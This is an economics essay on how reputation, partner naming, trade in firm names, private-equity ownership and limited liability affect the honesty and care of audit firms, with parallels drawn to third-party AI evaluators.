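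The firm can also threaten to dismiss him. A partner who lives off his own ten clients has 400 at stake in his position. If exposure always led to dismissal, his expected loss from giving in would be 40, exactly the cost of refusing. If he could take half his clients to another firm, his expected loss would be only 20, and he would give in. To deter him, an internal review, in which a second partner checks the work before the firm issues its opinion, would then need at least an 11% chance of catching him. The firm has good reason to run such reviews, but less reason to dismiss a partner whose false opinion is already public, because the dismissal might alert outsiders.

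Australian evidence suggests that this kind of dependence matters. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) reports on research by Gary Monroe and three co-authors into auditors who relied heavily on fees from a network of linked clients. The chance of a going-concern warning was about 3.3% with that reliance and 7.3% without it. Reynolds and Francis, by contrast, found that American offices were if anything stricter with their largest clients. Both results could be right, since an office may resist one large client while a partner hesitates to offend a whole group. The lower rate of warnings in Australia may also be partly because linked companies are sounder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

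### A name that partners share

Partners have a collective reputation when outsiders judge each of them by the whole firm's record. Each partner benefits from the firm's name but bears only part of the damage he does to it. If the partners in the example have equal shares, each bears 1% of the damage he does.

A shared name also gives partners a reason to watch one another. He, Pittman and Rui (2015), in *Reputational Implications for Partners After a Major Audit Failure*, suggest that this reason is stronger in large firms, where more colleagues could cause a scandal. But in the example, stopping the false report would gain the partners about 760 in total, or only 7.6 each. If checking a colleague's work costs 10, every partner will leave it to somebody else. Mutual monitoring should therefore work best where partners can easily see each other's work, as in a small office. It should be weaker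 in a big firm with no formal reviews, or where limited liability protects partners' savings from a colleague's mistakes.

In one study, He and colleagues examined how a scandal affected partners who had no part in it. Zhongtianqin, which had more listed clients than any other Chinese audit firm, collapsed in 2001 after approving accounts in which a client had invented 745m yuan of profit. Regulators cancelled the licences of the two partners who had signed, but left the other 17 free to work elsewhere. By 2009 only five of the 17 (29%) still audited listed companies, compared with 69 of 138 partners (50%) from other large firms. The former Zhongtianqin partners also charged lower fees and were less likely to find work at prominent firms. Lawsuits against auditors hardly ever succeeded in China, so the results probably reflect reputation more than fear of legal claims.

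The employment figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of the 17 had had a 50% chance of staying in the business, there would still have been about a 7% chance that five or fewer stayed. Losing an employer can also interrupt a career without any loss of reputation. However, Zhongtianqin had formed only a year earlier from two firms that still had separate staff and offices. Both halves lost their employer, but partners from the half that had audited the fraudulent client suffered more. Outsiders apparently blamed the partners from both halves, but blamed those from that half more.

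### How naming partners could backfire

If each audit report names the partner responsible, outsiders can judge him separately from the firm. This should make him more careful, but it may make his colleagues less watchful. In *What's in a Name?*, Basu and Shekhar (2021) model a firm with two partners. Some partners always report honestly, while others give in if the client presses hard enough. A partner earns more when investors are more confident that he is honest. In the second year the other partner may take over the audit and can see whether his predecessor reported what he had found. If he reveals that his predecessor did not, the firm dismisses the predecessor and investors find out.

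Suppose the first year's report turns out to be wrong. If partners are anonymous, investors don't know whether a new partner has taken over, so they partly suspect whoever now runs the audit. A new partner can clear himself by reporting his predecessor, since nobody would report himself. If names are public, investors already know the new partner wasn't responsible. He gains nothing by reporting his predecessor, so he stays silent if doing so has any downside. The first partner is then less likely to be exposed by his successor, but he has more to fear from investors, who know he was responsible.

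In the model, naming partners lowers audit quality only for clients that can exert moderate pressure. The most powerful clients get their way whether or not partners are named. With the weakest clients, a new partner gains too little from reporting his predecessor even when names are secret, so naming partners removes no useful monitoring. A firm could reduce the problem by paying higher rewards for good audits or by having someone else do the checking. Basu and Shekhar cite British data analysed by John and co-authors to support the claim that naming partners reduces monitoring.

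Naming partners also lets rival employers see which ones are good. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye show that a firm afraid of losing an able partner may give him easy clients to keep him from proving his skill, and leave harder audits to less able partners. If partners bid for clients themselves, they may low-ball difficult audits for the chance to impress other employers. The model assumes that partners never shirk or lie, so it leaves out the main benefit that regulators hope to get from naming.

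### What happened when naming became compulsory

The UK began requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names in 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change and with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. After the change, British companies had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to narrowly meet a profit target, and their auditors qualified more reports. Audit fees rose significantly. The results suggest that audits improved, though perhaps partly because partners did more work and charged for it.

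A similar Dutch rule seems to have made little difference. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits from before and after the rule, and also compared Dutch audits with British ones from a period when the UK had no such rule. They found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality.

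American firms have had to name the partner since January 2017, but on a separate form that may appear up to 35 days after the audit report first reaches the SEC. The partner still signs only the firm's name. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, compared the first year under the rule with the year before and found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in another paper called *What's in a Name?*, found similar improvements in several measures with the same kind of comparison. They then checked whether two other groups of companies had improved just as much. One group had already been naming its audit partners at shareholder meetings, and the other had received its audit reports just before the rule took effect.

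Comparing against these groups is the more convincing design because it removes improvements that would have happened anyway. Eight of nine quality measures showed no significant effect. Their confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than a third of a standard deviation, so a modest benefit remains possible. The ninth showed that companies recognised bad news in their profits sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the early disclosers, but not significantly relative to the other group.

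The British and American results need not contradict each other. American partners already faced annual inspections and more lawsuits, and signing a report may affect a partner more than being named on a form. The first year is also a poor test of reputation, because investors in 2017 had no record of earlier audits to link to the names. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction to the American forms either.

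### What a partner's record reveals

Partners in Sweden have signed their reports for much longer, so outsiders can follow them from client to client. *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter?* (Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni, 2013) tracked Big Four partners there from 2001 to 2008 and used a partner's earlier mistakes to predict later ones. Auditors gave no going-concern warning to 77% of the companies that went bankrupt within a year, and gave a needless warning to 4% of those that survived.

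Partners tended to repeat the same kind of mistake. Their firm's record didn't improve the prediction, so partners under the same Big Four name apparently had quite different standards. In an article for LSE, Knechel and his co-authors say that partners who had often missed bankruptcies were three to four times as likely to miss another. Since the average miss rate was already 77%, this must refer to odds or to a comparison with unusually careful partners.

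Banks seemed to respond to a partner's record of missed bankruptcies. They raised their estimates of a client's chance of insolvency by a full percentage point, from an average of about 1.9%, and charged the client more interest. Needless warnings had no such effect. The extra interest is a cost to the client, but it gives the client a reason to choose another partner. Kinney (2015), in *Discussion of "Does the Identity of Engagement Partner Matter?"*, points out that most of the companies were small and private, so the findings are an uncertain guide to rules for listed companies in America. Knechel and colleagues also could not tell whether compulsory signatures had made anyone more careful.

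In a study of listed companies in Taiwan, *Capital market consequences of audit partner quality*, Aobdia, Lin and Petacchi (2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to profits audited by better partners, which suggests that investors trusted those figures more. Investors also reacted well when a company replaced a weaker partner with a better one. According to *The Informativeness of Audit Partner Reputation*, when one of a Taiwanese partner's clients restated its accounts, his other clients were more likely to restate theirs the following year. The partner was also more likely to lose market share, as one would expect if his reputation were a bond.

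Clients seem to punish leniency more than excessive caution. *The Effect of Audit Report Failures on Audit Partner Reputation* (Chang, Choy and Duh, 2020) found that partners lost other clients and market share after failing to warn of a client's collapse, but not after giving a needless warning. This gives partners a reason to report honestly when a client is in trouble, but it could also encourage them to issue warnings merely to protect themselves.

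### Why clients follow a departing client

A local office can also have its own reputation, but clients may judge it by things other than audit quality. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), in *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks Due to Gains and Losses*, studied offices of the six largest American firms from 2001 to 2013. They examined 237 losses and 257 gains of a major client, meaning one of the largest 30% of companies in its industry. They left out most changes that looked like attempts to find a more lenient auditor.

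In the year after an office lost a major client, the odds that its other clients in the same industry would leave were an estimated 4.9 times as high. If 5% would normally leave, about 20% would leave after such a loss. The draft reports a 66% increase in the likelihood of leaving, but that figure assumes that half of all clients would normally leave. Gaining a major client attracted new clients to a similar degree. Both effects lasted two years and did not spread to the firm's other offices or to other industries in the same office.

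An audit office's fees for its other clients in an industry fell when losing a client meant it was no longer the city's leading auditor of that industry, and rose when gaining a client made it the leading auditor. The draft's estimates of about 10% are unreliable because they are calculated as the change in the logarithm of fees divided by the average logarithm.

Clients were moving towards offices whose audits were temporarily getting worse. When an office lost a major client, accruals among its other clients fell from 18.6% to 17.0% of assets, a sign of better audits. When an office gained one, they rose from 18.3% to 19.2%. Francis and colleagues think staff had more time after a loss and less after a gain, since the effect appeared only in the smaller offices.

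This pattern could give a large client more power over its auditor. Suppose an office has a major client and three others in the same industry, each worth 40, and the major client's departure makes each of the others 15 percentage points more likely to leave. If the major client leaves because the office refused its demand, the office's expected loss is 58 instead of 40. The danger may be smaller in practice, because Francis and colleagues found that other clients did not follow when the departing client appeared to be seeking a more lenient auditor.

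### A career as the bond

A firm with a weak reputation might still do good work if its partners had careers to protect, and the same could be true of the staff of a young AI evaluator. The partner in the earlier example earns £200,000 a year more than he could elsewhere. If he has 20 years left and a scandal would end his career, he has about £1.7m at stake. At a 10% chance of exposure, his expected loss is about £170,000, which outweighs any smaller personal gain. With five years left, the expected loss is only about £76,000.

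A partner close to retirement isn't always more willing to give in to a client. If he has three years left, losing the client costs him less, but losing his job costs him proportionally less too. He has more reason to give in if false accounts usually take five years to come to light, since he will have retired by then, or if the client offers him a private favour, which keeps its full value however soon he retires. A firm can respond by holding back part of his pay until several years after he leaves. Basu and Shekhar mention a theory by Bar-Isaac in which people work for their own reputation when young and for the firm's when old, which would require older partners to have a stake in the firm's future. These are predictions, since the studies of named partners compare their records, not their years to retirement.

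A career can serve as a bond only if outsiders can trace poor work to the right person. The innocent partners of Zhongtianqin suffered for work they hadn't done, and the prospect of suffering for colleagues' work weakens a partner's own reason to be careful. Naming the partner on the report helps, although a whole team does the audit. Clear attribution can also tempt a partner to hide old mistakes, because correcting last year's accounts may reveal that he missed something. Corona and Randhawa (2010), in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, show in a two-year model that concern for reputation can lead an auditor to misreport.

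Future employers and clients also have to want careful work. Prominent Chinese firms seem to have avoided the former Zhongtianqin partners, presumably to protect their own names. But He and colleagues also cite research on China in the 1990s, when new standards led auditors to qualify more reports. The large firms most likely to do so then lost market share. In such a market, a partner may advance his career by becoming known as lenient.

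## Using up a good name and selling it

A firm's name outlasts its partners' careers. The owners can keep earning a premium by doing careful work, or they can cut quality and collect the premium until clients notice. They may also be able to sell the name.

### Milking a name

Reputation milking means cutting quality while still charging the price that a good name commands. Suppose an audit firm's name earns it a premium of $5m a year, careless work would save it $3m a year, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm stays honest, the name is worth $5m ÷ 0.10, or $50m. If it milks the name, it collects $8m a year until someone exposes it, and then nothing. With a yearly detection probability of d, milking is worth

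$8m ÷ (0.10 + d).

| Chance of exposure each year | Value of milking | Value of honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $73m | $50m |
| 2% | $67m | $50m |
| 6% | $50m | $50m |
| 10% | $40m | $50m |
| 20% | $27m | $50m |

Milking therefore pays when the yearly chance of exposure is below 6%, which matches the result of the earlier formula for the necessary premium. At a 2% chance, a milking firm would survive for 50 years on average, so milking need not look like a last grab for cash. A more impatient owner, who discounts the future at 20% a year, would milk the name at any chance of exposure below 12%.

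A firm's work can also get worse without anyone choosing it. Its best specialists may retire, or its methods may fall behind its clients' business. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes hidden information, where buyers are unsure how able a seller is, from hidden action, where they are unsure how hard it will try. Honest decline is a case of hidden information, while milking is hidden action. Clients have good reason to leave in either case, but the threat of losing them deters only milking. A firm that has lost its skill can respond by hiring better people, if it realises that its work has got worse.

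Outsiders who see only a bad audit can't tell whether the firm is milking its reputation or has honestly declined. The firm's spending is a better clue, because milking saves money and honest decline does not. If hours per audit fall while fees hold steady, milking is the more likely explanation, although better software could also reduce the hours. The distinction is less clear when partners know their work has deteriorated and keep charging the old price.

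### How a name can have a price

Suppose the owner of the $50m name will retire in five years and cannot sell it. Five years of honest premiums are worth $19m to him today. If the chance of exposure is 10%, exploiting the name for those five years is worth about $25m, so he exploits it, whereas a permanent owner would have protected it.

If a retiring owner can sell an undamaged name for $50m, careless work in his last year would save him $3m but carry a 10% chance of losing the $50m, an expected loss of $5m. He stays honest as long as the chance of exposure is at least 6%, the same threshold as for an owner who never retires. The sale also gives the impatient owner a reason to stay honest, because he too has $50m to lose at the end of the year.

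The economist David Kreps presented this idea at a conference in Japan in 1984 and published it in English in 1990. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, describes the firm in Kreps's theory as an intangible name used by successive short-lived owners. The course notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) set out the underlying game. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he is honest, both get 1. If he abuses her trust, he gets 2 and she gets −1. A seller who plays only once will abuse her trust, so she refuses to deal with him.

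Now suppose each seller buys the name at the start of his career and sells it at the end for the same price, p, provided nobody has ever abused trust under that name. An honest seller earns 1 and gets p back, so he nets 1, while a dishonest one earns 2 but is left with a worthless name, so he nets 2 − p. Honesty is therefore more profitable if p is more than 1, even though each seller stays for only one round.

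Buyers also have to recognise an abuse of trust, which is difficult in situations that the parties to a contract did not foresee. Kreps thought that a firm's culture helped by supplying simple principles that people inside and outside the firm could use to judge its conduct.

The weak point of Kreps's model is that a name is valuable only because everyone expects it to be. If buyers stopped trusting named sellers, nobody would pay for a name, sellers would have no reason to be honest, and the distrust would be justified. The model also doesn't determine the price of a name, and in it honest dealing never makes a name more valuable.

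### Why secrecy can keep a name valuable

*What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (Tadelis, 1999) describes a source of value for names besides such expectations. In its model, some owners are better than others, and clients see a firm's record but not whether the firm has changed hands. Clients can therefore mistake a newcomer who buys a good name for the person who earned it.

The course notes *Tadelis (2001)* (2016) contain formulas from a later version of the model, which let us calculate the effect. Suppose clients would pay 100 for a job that was certain to succeed. Half of all owners are reliable and succeed 80% of the time. The other half could do as well with enough effort, but assume for now that they make none and always fail. Everyone works for two periods, and an owner who fails can start again under a new name at no cost.

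If nobody can sell a name, a past success proves that the owner is reliable, so clients pay 80. Firms without a record are either newcomers or firms that failed and changed their names to hide it. Only 37.5% of these are reliable, so clients pay them 30. A good record is worth an extra 50.

If retiring owners can secretly sell their names, newcomers end up with half of the good ones. When reliable and unreliable newcomers are equally likely to buy, 75% of the firms with good names are reliable. Clients pay firms with good names 60 and firms without a record about 27, so a good name sells for the difference, about 33. If clients could see the sale, they would regard a bought name as no better than a new one, and nobody would pay for it.

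*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) uses this model to study effort. A young owner who succeeds can charge 33 more in the next period, and a retiring owner who succeeds can sell the name for 33. Since both gain the same amount from success, they make the same effort, and Tadelis calls these incentives "ageless". In an earlier abstract of the paper, Tadelis warns that the market for names can collapse if changes of ownership become public, which would leave retiring owners with no reason to make an effort.

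This arrangement lowers young owners' reward for success from 50 to 33, because clients discount every good name once they know that some have been sold. With reliable owners succeeding 80% of the time, trade would raise the young owner's reward only if more than 83% of all owners were reliable. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008) describes a similar trade-off, in which good owners are more likely to sell their trademarks at retirement but earn less from their reputations while they work.

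Filipovich (2002), in *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard*, doubts that letting sellers trade names reduces cheating overall. If every seller worked honestly, a good record would distinguish nobody, and nobody would pay for one. The prospect of selling a name can therefore discourage old sellers from cheating only if some young sellers cheat, and in his models the extra cheating by the young cancels out the better behaviour of the old. Trade can even make matters worse, since a cheat may be able to buy a clean record and carry on cheating.

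A model by Fang produced the opposite result. Filipovich traces the disagreement to what a good record reveals. In Fang's model, bad sellers never succeed, so a success proves ability. In Filipovich's model, a dishonest seller can build a good record as easily as an honest one. Auditing is closer to Filipovich's model, because a careless auditor can also build up a clean record. So the chance to sell an audit firm's name probably wouldn't improve audits as much as Tadelis's model suggests.

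### Who buys a good name

The highest bidder for a good name may be a buyer who plans to use it up. If the chance of exposure is 10%, an honest buyer would pay up to $50m for the name in the first example, while a buyer who plans to use it up would pay only $40m. If the chance is 2%, the dishonest buyer would pay up to $67m and outbid any honest buyer.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 1998; journal version 2001) models a market in which competent firms can choose between high and low quality, inept firms can produce only low quality, and customers get unreliable signals of what they have bought. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they can build into a good one. Inept newcomers buy either a poor reputation or a very good one, which they then use up. A few bad results do little damage to a very good reputation, so it lasts an inept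 firm longer than a weaker one would.

Tadelis's 1999 model also rules out a market in which only good owners buy good names. If clients believed that only good owners bought them, they would forgive an occasional failure, and a good name would be easy to keep. Bad owners would then be eager to buy one because, unlike good owners, they couldn't build one themselves. Able owners cannot outbid the others in his 2002 model either. Both theories therefore imply that a good name does not guarantee a good owner. Tadelis mainly shows why a retiring owner would look after a name, while Mailath and Samuelson mainly show how its next owner might waste it.

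### When clients can see the sale

Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, argue that a reputation can survive an open sale. Their example is the sale of a German doctor's practice, where patients notice the new doctor. Private patients are the most valuable, because the doctor may charge a multiple of the standard fee for treating them, but they are also the most likely to leave. A guide for German doctors put the share who go elsewhere after a change of owner at 30% on average, yet practices with many private patients still sell at a premium.

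In their model, patients learn how good the new doctor is from one treatment. A bad doctor who buys a practice full of private patients loses many of them after one period, while a good doctor keeps them for years. Good doctors can therefore pay more for such a practice, and bad doctors end up buying the ones with few private patients. Patients who understand this have reason to stay after the sale, which is why buyers will pay for the practice.

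The result depends on patients being able to judge the treatment. Audit clients rarely can judge an audit, so a careless new owner might keep them for as long as a careful one would. When an audit firm is sold, the same partners usually go on serving the same clients. Clients therefore learn from the announcement that the owner's incentives may have changed, but little about the skill of the people checking their accounts. Neither Tadelis nor Hakenes and Peitz allow for this, since the owner in their models does the work.

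### Plumbers with new names

An owner who has damaged a name can also drop it. Some plumbing firms in Illinois apparently do this, although Klein and Leffler assumed that cheats could not return under another name. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a residential plumbing firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the mean was 133.2% more likely to change its name than a firm with an average record. According to *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics*, about 8% of these firms changed names within a year. If 8% were the chance for a firm with an average record, the chance for the firm with more complaints would be about 19%.

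Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or close. Firms that had spent more on advertising and other firm-specific investments were more likely to change their names than to close. This is a little surprising if advertising acts as collateral, as Klein and Leffler thought, because a firm that changes its name should lose much of what it spent on the old one. But the comparison is only between renaming and closing, and closing might have cost the firm even more.

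Some firms avoid the choice by using several names at once. McDevitt (2011) reports in *“A” Business by Any Other Name* that plumbing firms with more than one name received more complaints. Firms whose names began with an A or a number, which put them near the top of alphabetical listings, averaged more than five times as many complaints as other firms. They also charged higher prices and were more common in larger markets, where customers presumably know less about each firm.

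Large companies rename themselves much less often. *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics* cites a study by Wu which found that about 0.5% of listed American companies did so each year between 1925 and 2000. A large audit firm would have even more trouble hiding behind a new name, since regulators track it and its clients have to tell investors who audits them. Easy renaming is not always harmful, because an owner with a hopeless reputation has little to gain from working harder, and a fresh start may give him a reputation to protect.

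### The return of the Andersen name

Arthur Andersen's name became synonymous with bad auditing in 2002, but another firm later chose to use it. Former Andersen tax partners founded that firm in 2002 as a tax practice called WTAS. It became Andersen Tax in 2014, and its successor, Andersen Group, listed its shares in New York in December 2025.

Nobody was deceived about the connection, so this is not the secret trade in Tadelis's model. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to ask what a reputation is for, and that question helps here. Companies that would never have accepted an Andersen audit could still associate the name with good tax advice. A tax client needs an adviser who is competent and loyal to it, whereas an auditor's name has to reassure outsiders.

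The revival came too late to have much effect on Andersen's bond in 2002, since most of the partners gained nothing from it. But a name that keeps some value after a scandal is weaker collateral if its owners can collect that value. If the $50m name could still sell for $10m after exposure, its owner would have only $40m to lose, and milking it in the last year would be profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 7.5%, instead of 6%.

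The consulting business that once shared Andersen's name was lucky to lose it before the scandal. It had to give up the name after an arbitration and became Accenture at the start of 2001. A firm that changes its name is therefore not always hiding something.

### Private equity and the owner's horizon

In many large accounting partnerships, partners pay in capital when they join and take the same sum out when they leave. They cannot sell their share of the firm's name, so a partner two years from retirement has little stake in what the name will be worth in ten years. Since 2021, private-equity funds, which buy businesses to resell them later, have offered partners a way to sell their share. TowerBrook Capital Partners bought a stake in EisnerAmper in 2021, and a group led by New Mountain Capital bought a majority of Grant Thornton's American business in 2024.

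American states generally require licensed accountants to own most of any firm that performs audits, so these deals split the business in two. The accountants keep the audit firm, and the investors buy into a separate company that sells tax and consulting services and provides the audit firm with staff and offices.

The prospect of such a deal should make partners more careful with the name, for the reason Tadelis gives, but after the sale they have less to lose. Suppose the partners owned all of the $50m name and have sold 60% of it. A client offers them a private favour worth $3m for a false report, with a 10% chance of exposure. Before the sale, their expected loss would have been $5m, and they would have refused. It is now $2m, so they would gain by accepting. The investors bear the other $3m and would want to stop them, but the split is supposed to keep investors out of audit decisions.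 A fund can reduce the danger by paying the partners partly in shares they cannot sell for several years.

The fund itself expects to sell, and the resale price can give even a short-term owner a reason to protect the name. New Mountain Capital sold its stake in another accounting firm, Citrin Cooperman, to Blackstone in 2025, little more than three years after buying in. If bad audits take five years to come to light, an owner that leaves after three can pass the damage on to the next one. But the next owner, unlike clients, can ask for a review of the firm's work before paying and can hold back part of the price. A careful buyer might therefore discover poor work sooner than clients would, and frequent sales would then raise d.

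Borrowing has the opposite effect. If the fund borrows $30m of the $50m it pays for the name, and the lenders have no claim on its other assets, a scandal costs the fund only $20m. In its last year, milking the name for a gain of $3m is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 15%. Clients could not learn this from a public announcement of the sale alone. They would also need to know how much the new owner had borrowed and when it meant to sell, as would anyone relying on an AI evaluator that had changed its owner or legal form.

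## Harms larger than everything the evaluator owns

Suppose, as before, that an extra week of testing costs an evaluator $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $1bn disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That week is worth $1m to the people at risk. But if everything the evaluator has, including its franchise value, is worth $20m, it can lose at most $20m in the disaster. The week is then worth at most $20,000 to the evaluator, so a purely calculating one would skip it.

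An evaluator that could cause more harm than it can pay for is judgment-proof. It has no financial reason to care about the part of the harm that exceeds its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the care people take.

### Care and wealth

In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care. An accident causing harm H happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

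x + p(x) × H.

Under strict liability, the injurer has to pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. But a court cannot collect more than the injurer's assets, y. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. When y is less than H, an injurer that cares only about its average cost therefore minimises

x + p(x) × y.

Suppose an evaluator worth $20m could make a mistake that leads to $100bn of harm, and $1m of extra testing would cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the testing would save society $500m (0.5% of $100bn) but save the evaluator only $100,000 (0.5% of $20m). The testing would be worth its cost to the evaluator only if it had at least $200m to lose.

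Further testing would presumably reduce the risk by less. If spending x million dollars lowers the risk to 1% ÷ (1 + x), evaluators of different sizes would choose the following levels of care.

| Evaluator's assets | Care under strict liability | Remaining risk | Care under a negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | nothing | 1% | nothing |
| $400m | $1m | 0.5% | $1m |
| $10bn | $9m | 0.1% | $9m |
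| $40bn | $19m | 0.05% | $31m |
| $100bn | $31m | 0.03% | $31m |

Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell assumes that the law requires the level of care that is best for society, about $31m here. An evaluator with $40bn could spend $19m on care and face an expected liability of $20m, for a total of $39m. It meets the standard because spending $31m is cheaper and leaves it owing nothing even if the disaster happens. Strict liability gives a weaker incentive to take care, because extra care makes a payment less likely but never rules it out.

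In this example, the negligence rule works better than strict liability for evaluators worth between about $25bn and $100bn. An evaluator worth less than $25bn saves money by ignoring the standard, so it takes the same care as it would under strict liability. Neither rule gives the $20m evaluator a reason to spend anything.

Shavell also points out that injurers with few assets take on risky activities they should avoid. An electricity company worth $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would bear so little of them. An evaluator faces a similar choice when a developer asks for an opinion on a model that nobody knows how to test properly. If giving the opinion adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $100bn disaster, the expected loss is $100m for other people but only $20,000 for the evaluator. The evaluator would accept any fee that covered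 its costs and the $20,000. A negligence rule doesn't solve this, since an injurer that takes proper care pays nothing for the risk that remains.

Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention while driving, which leaves the injurer's assets untouched. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, examine Beard's objection that when care costs money, every dollar spent on it is a dollar that a court can no longer take. If the chance of an accident is 50%, a dollar of care costs the injurer only 50 cents on average, and the injurer may even take too much care. If the chance is 1%, that dollar costs 99 cents, so Beard's objection makes little difference to rare disasters.

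In Miceli and Segerson's model, victims don't sue if the two sides' legal costs would use up the injurer's remaining assets. If a trial would cost each side $3m, nobody would sue an evaluator with less than $6m, so the threat of liability would give it no reason to be careful.

### The most a reputation can add

An evaluator can't lose more than it owns, even counting the value of its reputation. Suppose it is worth $20m, with $5m in the bank and $15m of franchise value. A scandal could destroy the $15m and a court could take the $5m, but the evaluator would lose no more than $20m whether the harm was $20m or $100bn. Its reputational bond is at most $15m.

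The evaluator may also escape blame. If there is only a 20% chance that people would trace the disaster to the evaluator's mistake, the $1m precaution is worth $20,000 to the evaluator instead of $100,000.

Large audit firms have more to lose, but still very little compared with a catastrophe. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, cite a 2006 estimate by the consultancy London Economics that a court award of €200m to €400m could bring down one of the Big Four firms in the UK. An award of €30m to €40m could bring down a smaller firm. The three largest claims against the biggest British firms already averaged £487m in 1993, up from £38.9m ten years earlier, although claimants often receive less than they ask for.

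A harm of $100bn is hundreds of times larger than the award that could close one of these firms. If society values preventing one death at $10m, an assumed round figure, then $100bn corresponds to 10,000 deaths, and the evaluator's $20m would cover two of them.

Giving the work to a much larger firm would therefore help only a little. In the table, an evaluator with $400m at stake spends $1m on care, but society would want it to spend $31m.

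### Deterring cheating takes a smaller bond

Defenders of reputation can reply that a bond need not be as large as the harm. An evaluator refrains from cheating if the chance of detection times the bond (d × B) is greater than the gain from cheating (G), regardless of the harm. If the chance of detection is 20%, a bond of just over $5m deters an evaluator that could save $1m by making up the results of tests it had promised. An evaluator with a $15m bond would do the tests even if a false report could cause $100bn of harm.

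The American judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned similarly in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, a case about the audits of Continental Illinois Bank. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) quotes his opinion that two years' audit fees "could not approach the losses" the firm would suffer if people thought it would cover up a client's fraud. Easterbrook conceded that the partners on the audit might have had different interests from their firm, but thought a cover-up would end even the most promising career.

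Easterbrook compared the fees with the loss after exposure but left out the chance of exposure. If an auditor stood to gain $2m from the client and had a 1% chance of being caught, its bond would have to exceed $200m to deter cheating. His argument is much stronger when someone can discover cheating without waiting for a disaster. For example, a second team could repeat an AI evaluator's tests, or a funder could ask to see the records.

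### Choosing how careful to be

An evaluator may keep all its promises and still do too little, because it can leave out tests that nobody asked for. If people would blame it only after a disaster, the $1m precaution lowers its chance of losing the bond by at most 0.5 percentage points. The bond would have to be worth at least $1m ÷ 0.005, or $200m, to make the precaution worthwhile for the evaluator. If blame followed only 20% of disasters, the bond would have to be worth at least $1bn.

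The larger the possible harm, the more care is worth taking. If the possible harm in the example rises from $100bn to $1tn, the best level of care rises from $31m to $99m. But the evaluator's choice doesn't change, because it has no more to lose than before.

A clear testing standard can make a small bond more useful. If a funder or regulator requires the $1m of extra tests and checks whether the evaluator has done them, skipping them becomes a form of cheating. At a 20% chance of detection, a bond just over $5m is again enough to deter it. The negligence rule also works by tying the penalty to the evaluator's conduct.

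This solution requires someone to know in advance which tests are worth doing. That may be realistic for a familiar danger, but with a new kind of AI model, the evaluator may be the first to learn that its tests are inadequate. It then has to decide whether to spend more money on a problem nobody else has noticed. The standard gives it no reason to do so, and the risk of losing its bond gives it very little.

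### When a clean report is worth more than the evaluator

The reply about cheating also assumes that G is small. This is reasonable if the evaluator only saves money by skipping some tests, but a developer may have far more at stake. Suppose an unfavourable report would delay a model's release and cost the developer $500m. The developer could offer $50m for a clean report and come out well ahead. A calculating evaluator worth $20m would accept even if exposure were certain. At a 20% chance of exposure, only a bond above $250m would make it refuse.

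As in McLennan and Park's model, the bribe comes out of what the client would gain from a false report, so it can exceed anything the evaluator could earn honestly. A direct payment of $50m would be hard to hide and could send people to prison. Shavell notes that the fear of prison can deter people who have too few assets to be deterred by the threat of losing them. A developer would more likely offer something with an innocent explanation, such as a large research contract or well-paid jobs for the evaluator's staff.

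The temptation to report falsely may also grow with the potential harm. A more capable model can usually earn more for its developer and may also be able to do more harm. In that case, G is largest for the models on which a false report would be most damaging, even though the condition for honesty doesn't include the harm.

### What auditors' wealth is worth to their clients

If an auditor's wealth limits what victims can recover, wealthier auditors should be able to charge more. In *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, Dye (1993) showed that audit fees depend on both the value of the information in the audit and the value of the right to claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to be substandard.

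Dye treats the right to sue an auditor as an option because it pays out only if things go wrong. Suppose a bank lends a company $100m and there is a 2% chance that it will lose the whole amount after a substandard audit. The bank's right to sue is worth $200,000 if the auditor has $10m, and $2m if the auditor has $100m. The company could therefore pay the wealthier auditor up to $1.8m more for an identical report, provided the bank passed on the benefit through a cheaper loan. An AI evaluator with $20m can sell almost no insurance of this kind against a catastrophe, because a claim on everything it owns would cover only 0.02% of a $100bn loss.

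The same wealth makes an auditor an attractive target for lawsuits, so its owners have reason to move their money out of plaintiffs' reach. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) models what happens when auditors may form limited-liability companies. It predicts that the wealthiest auditors will do so, take wealth out of their companies and earn higher profits than before, while the least wealthy will leave the market or earn less.

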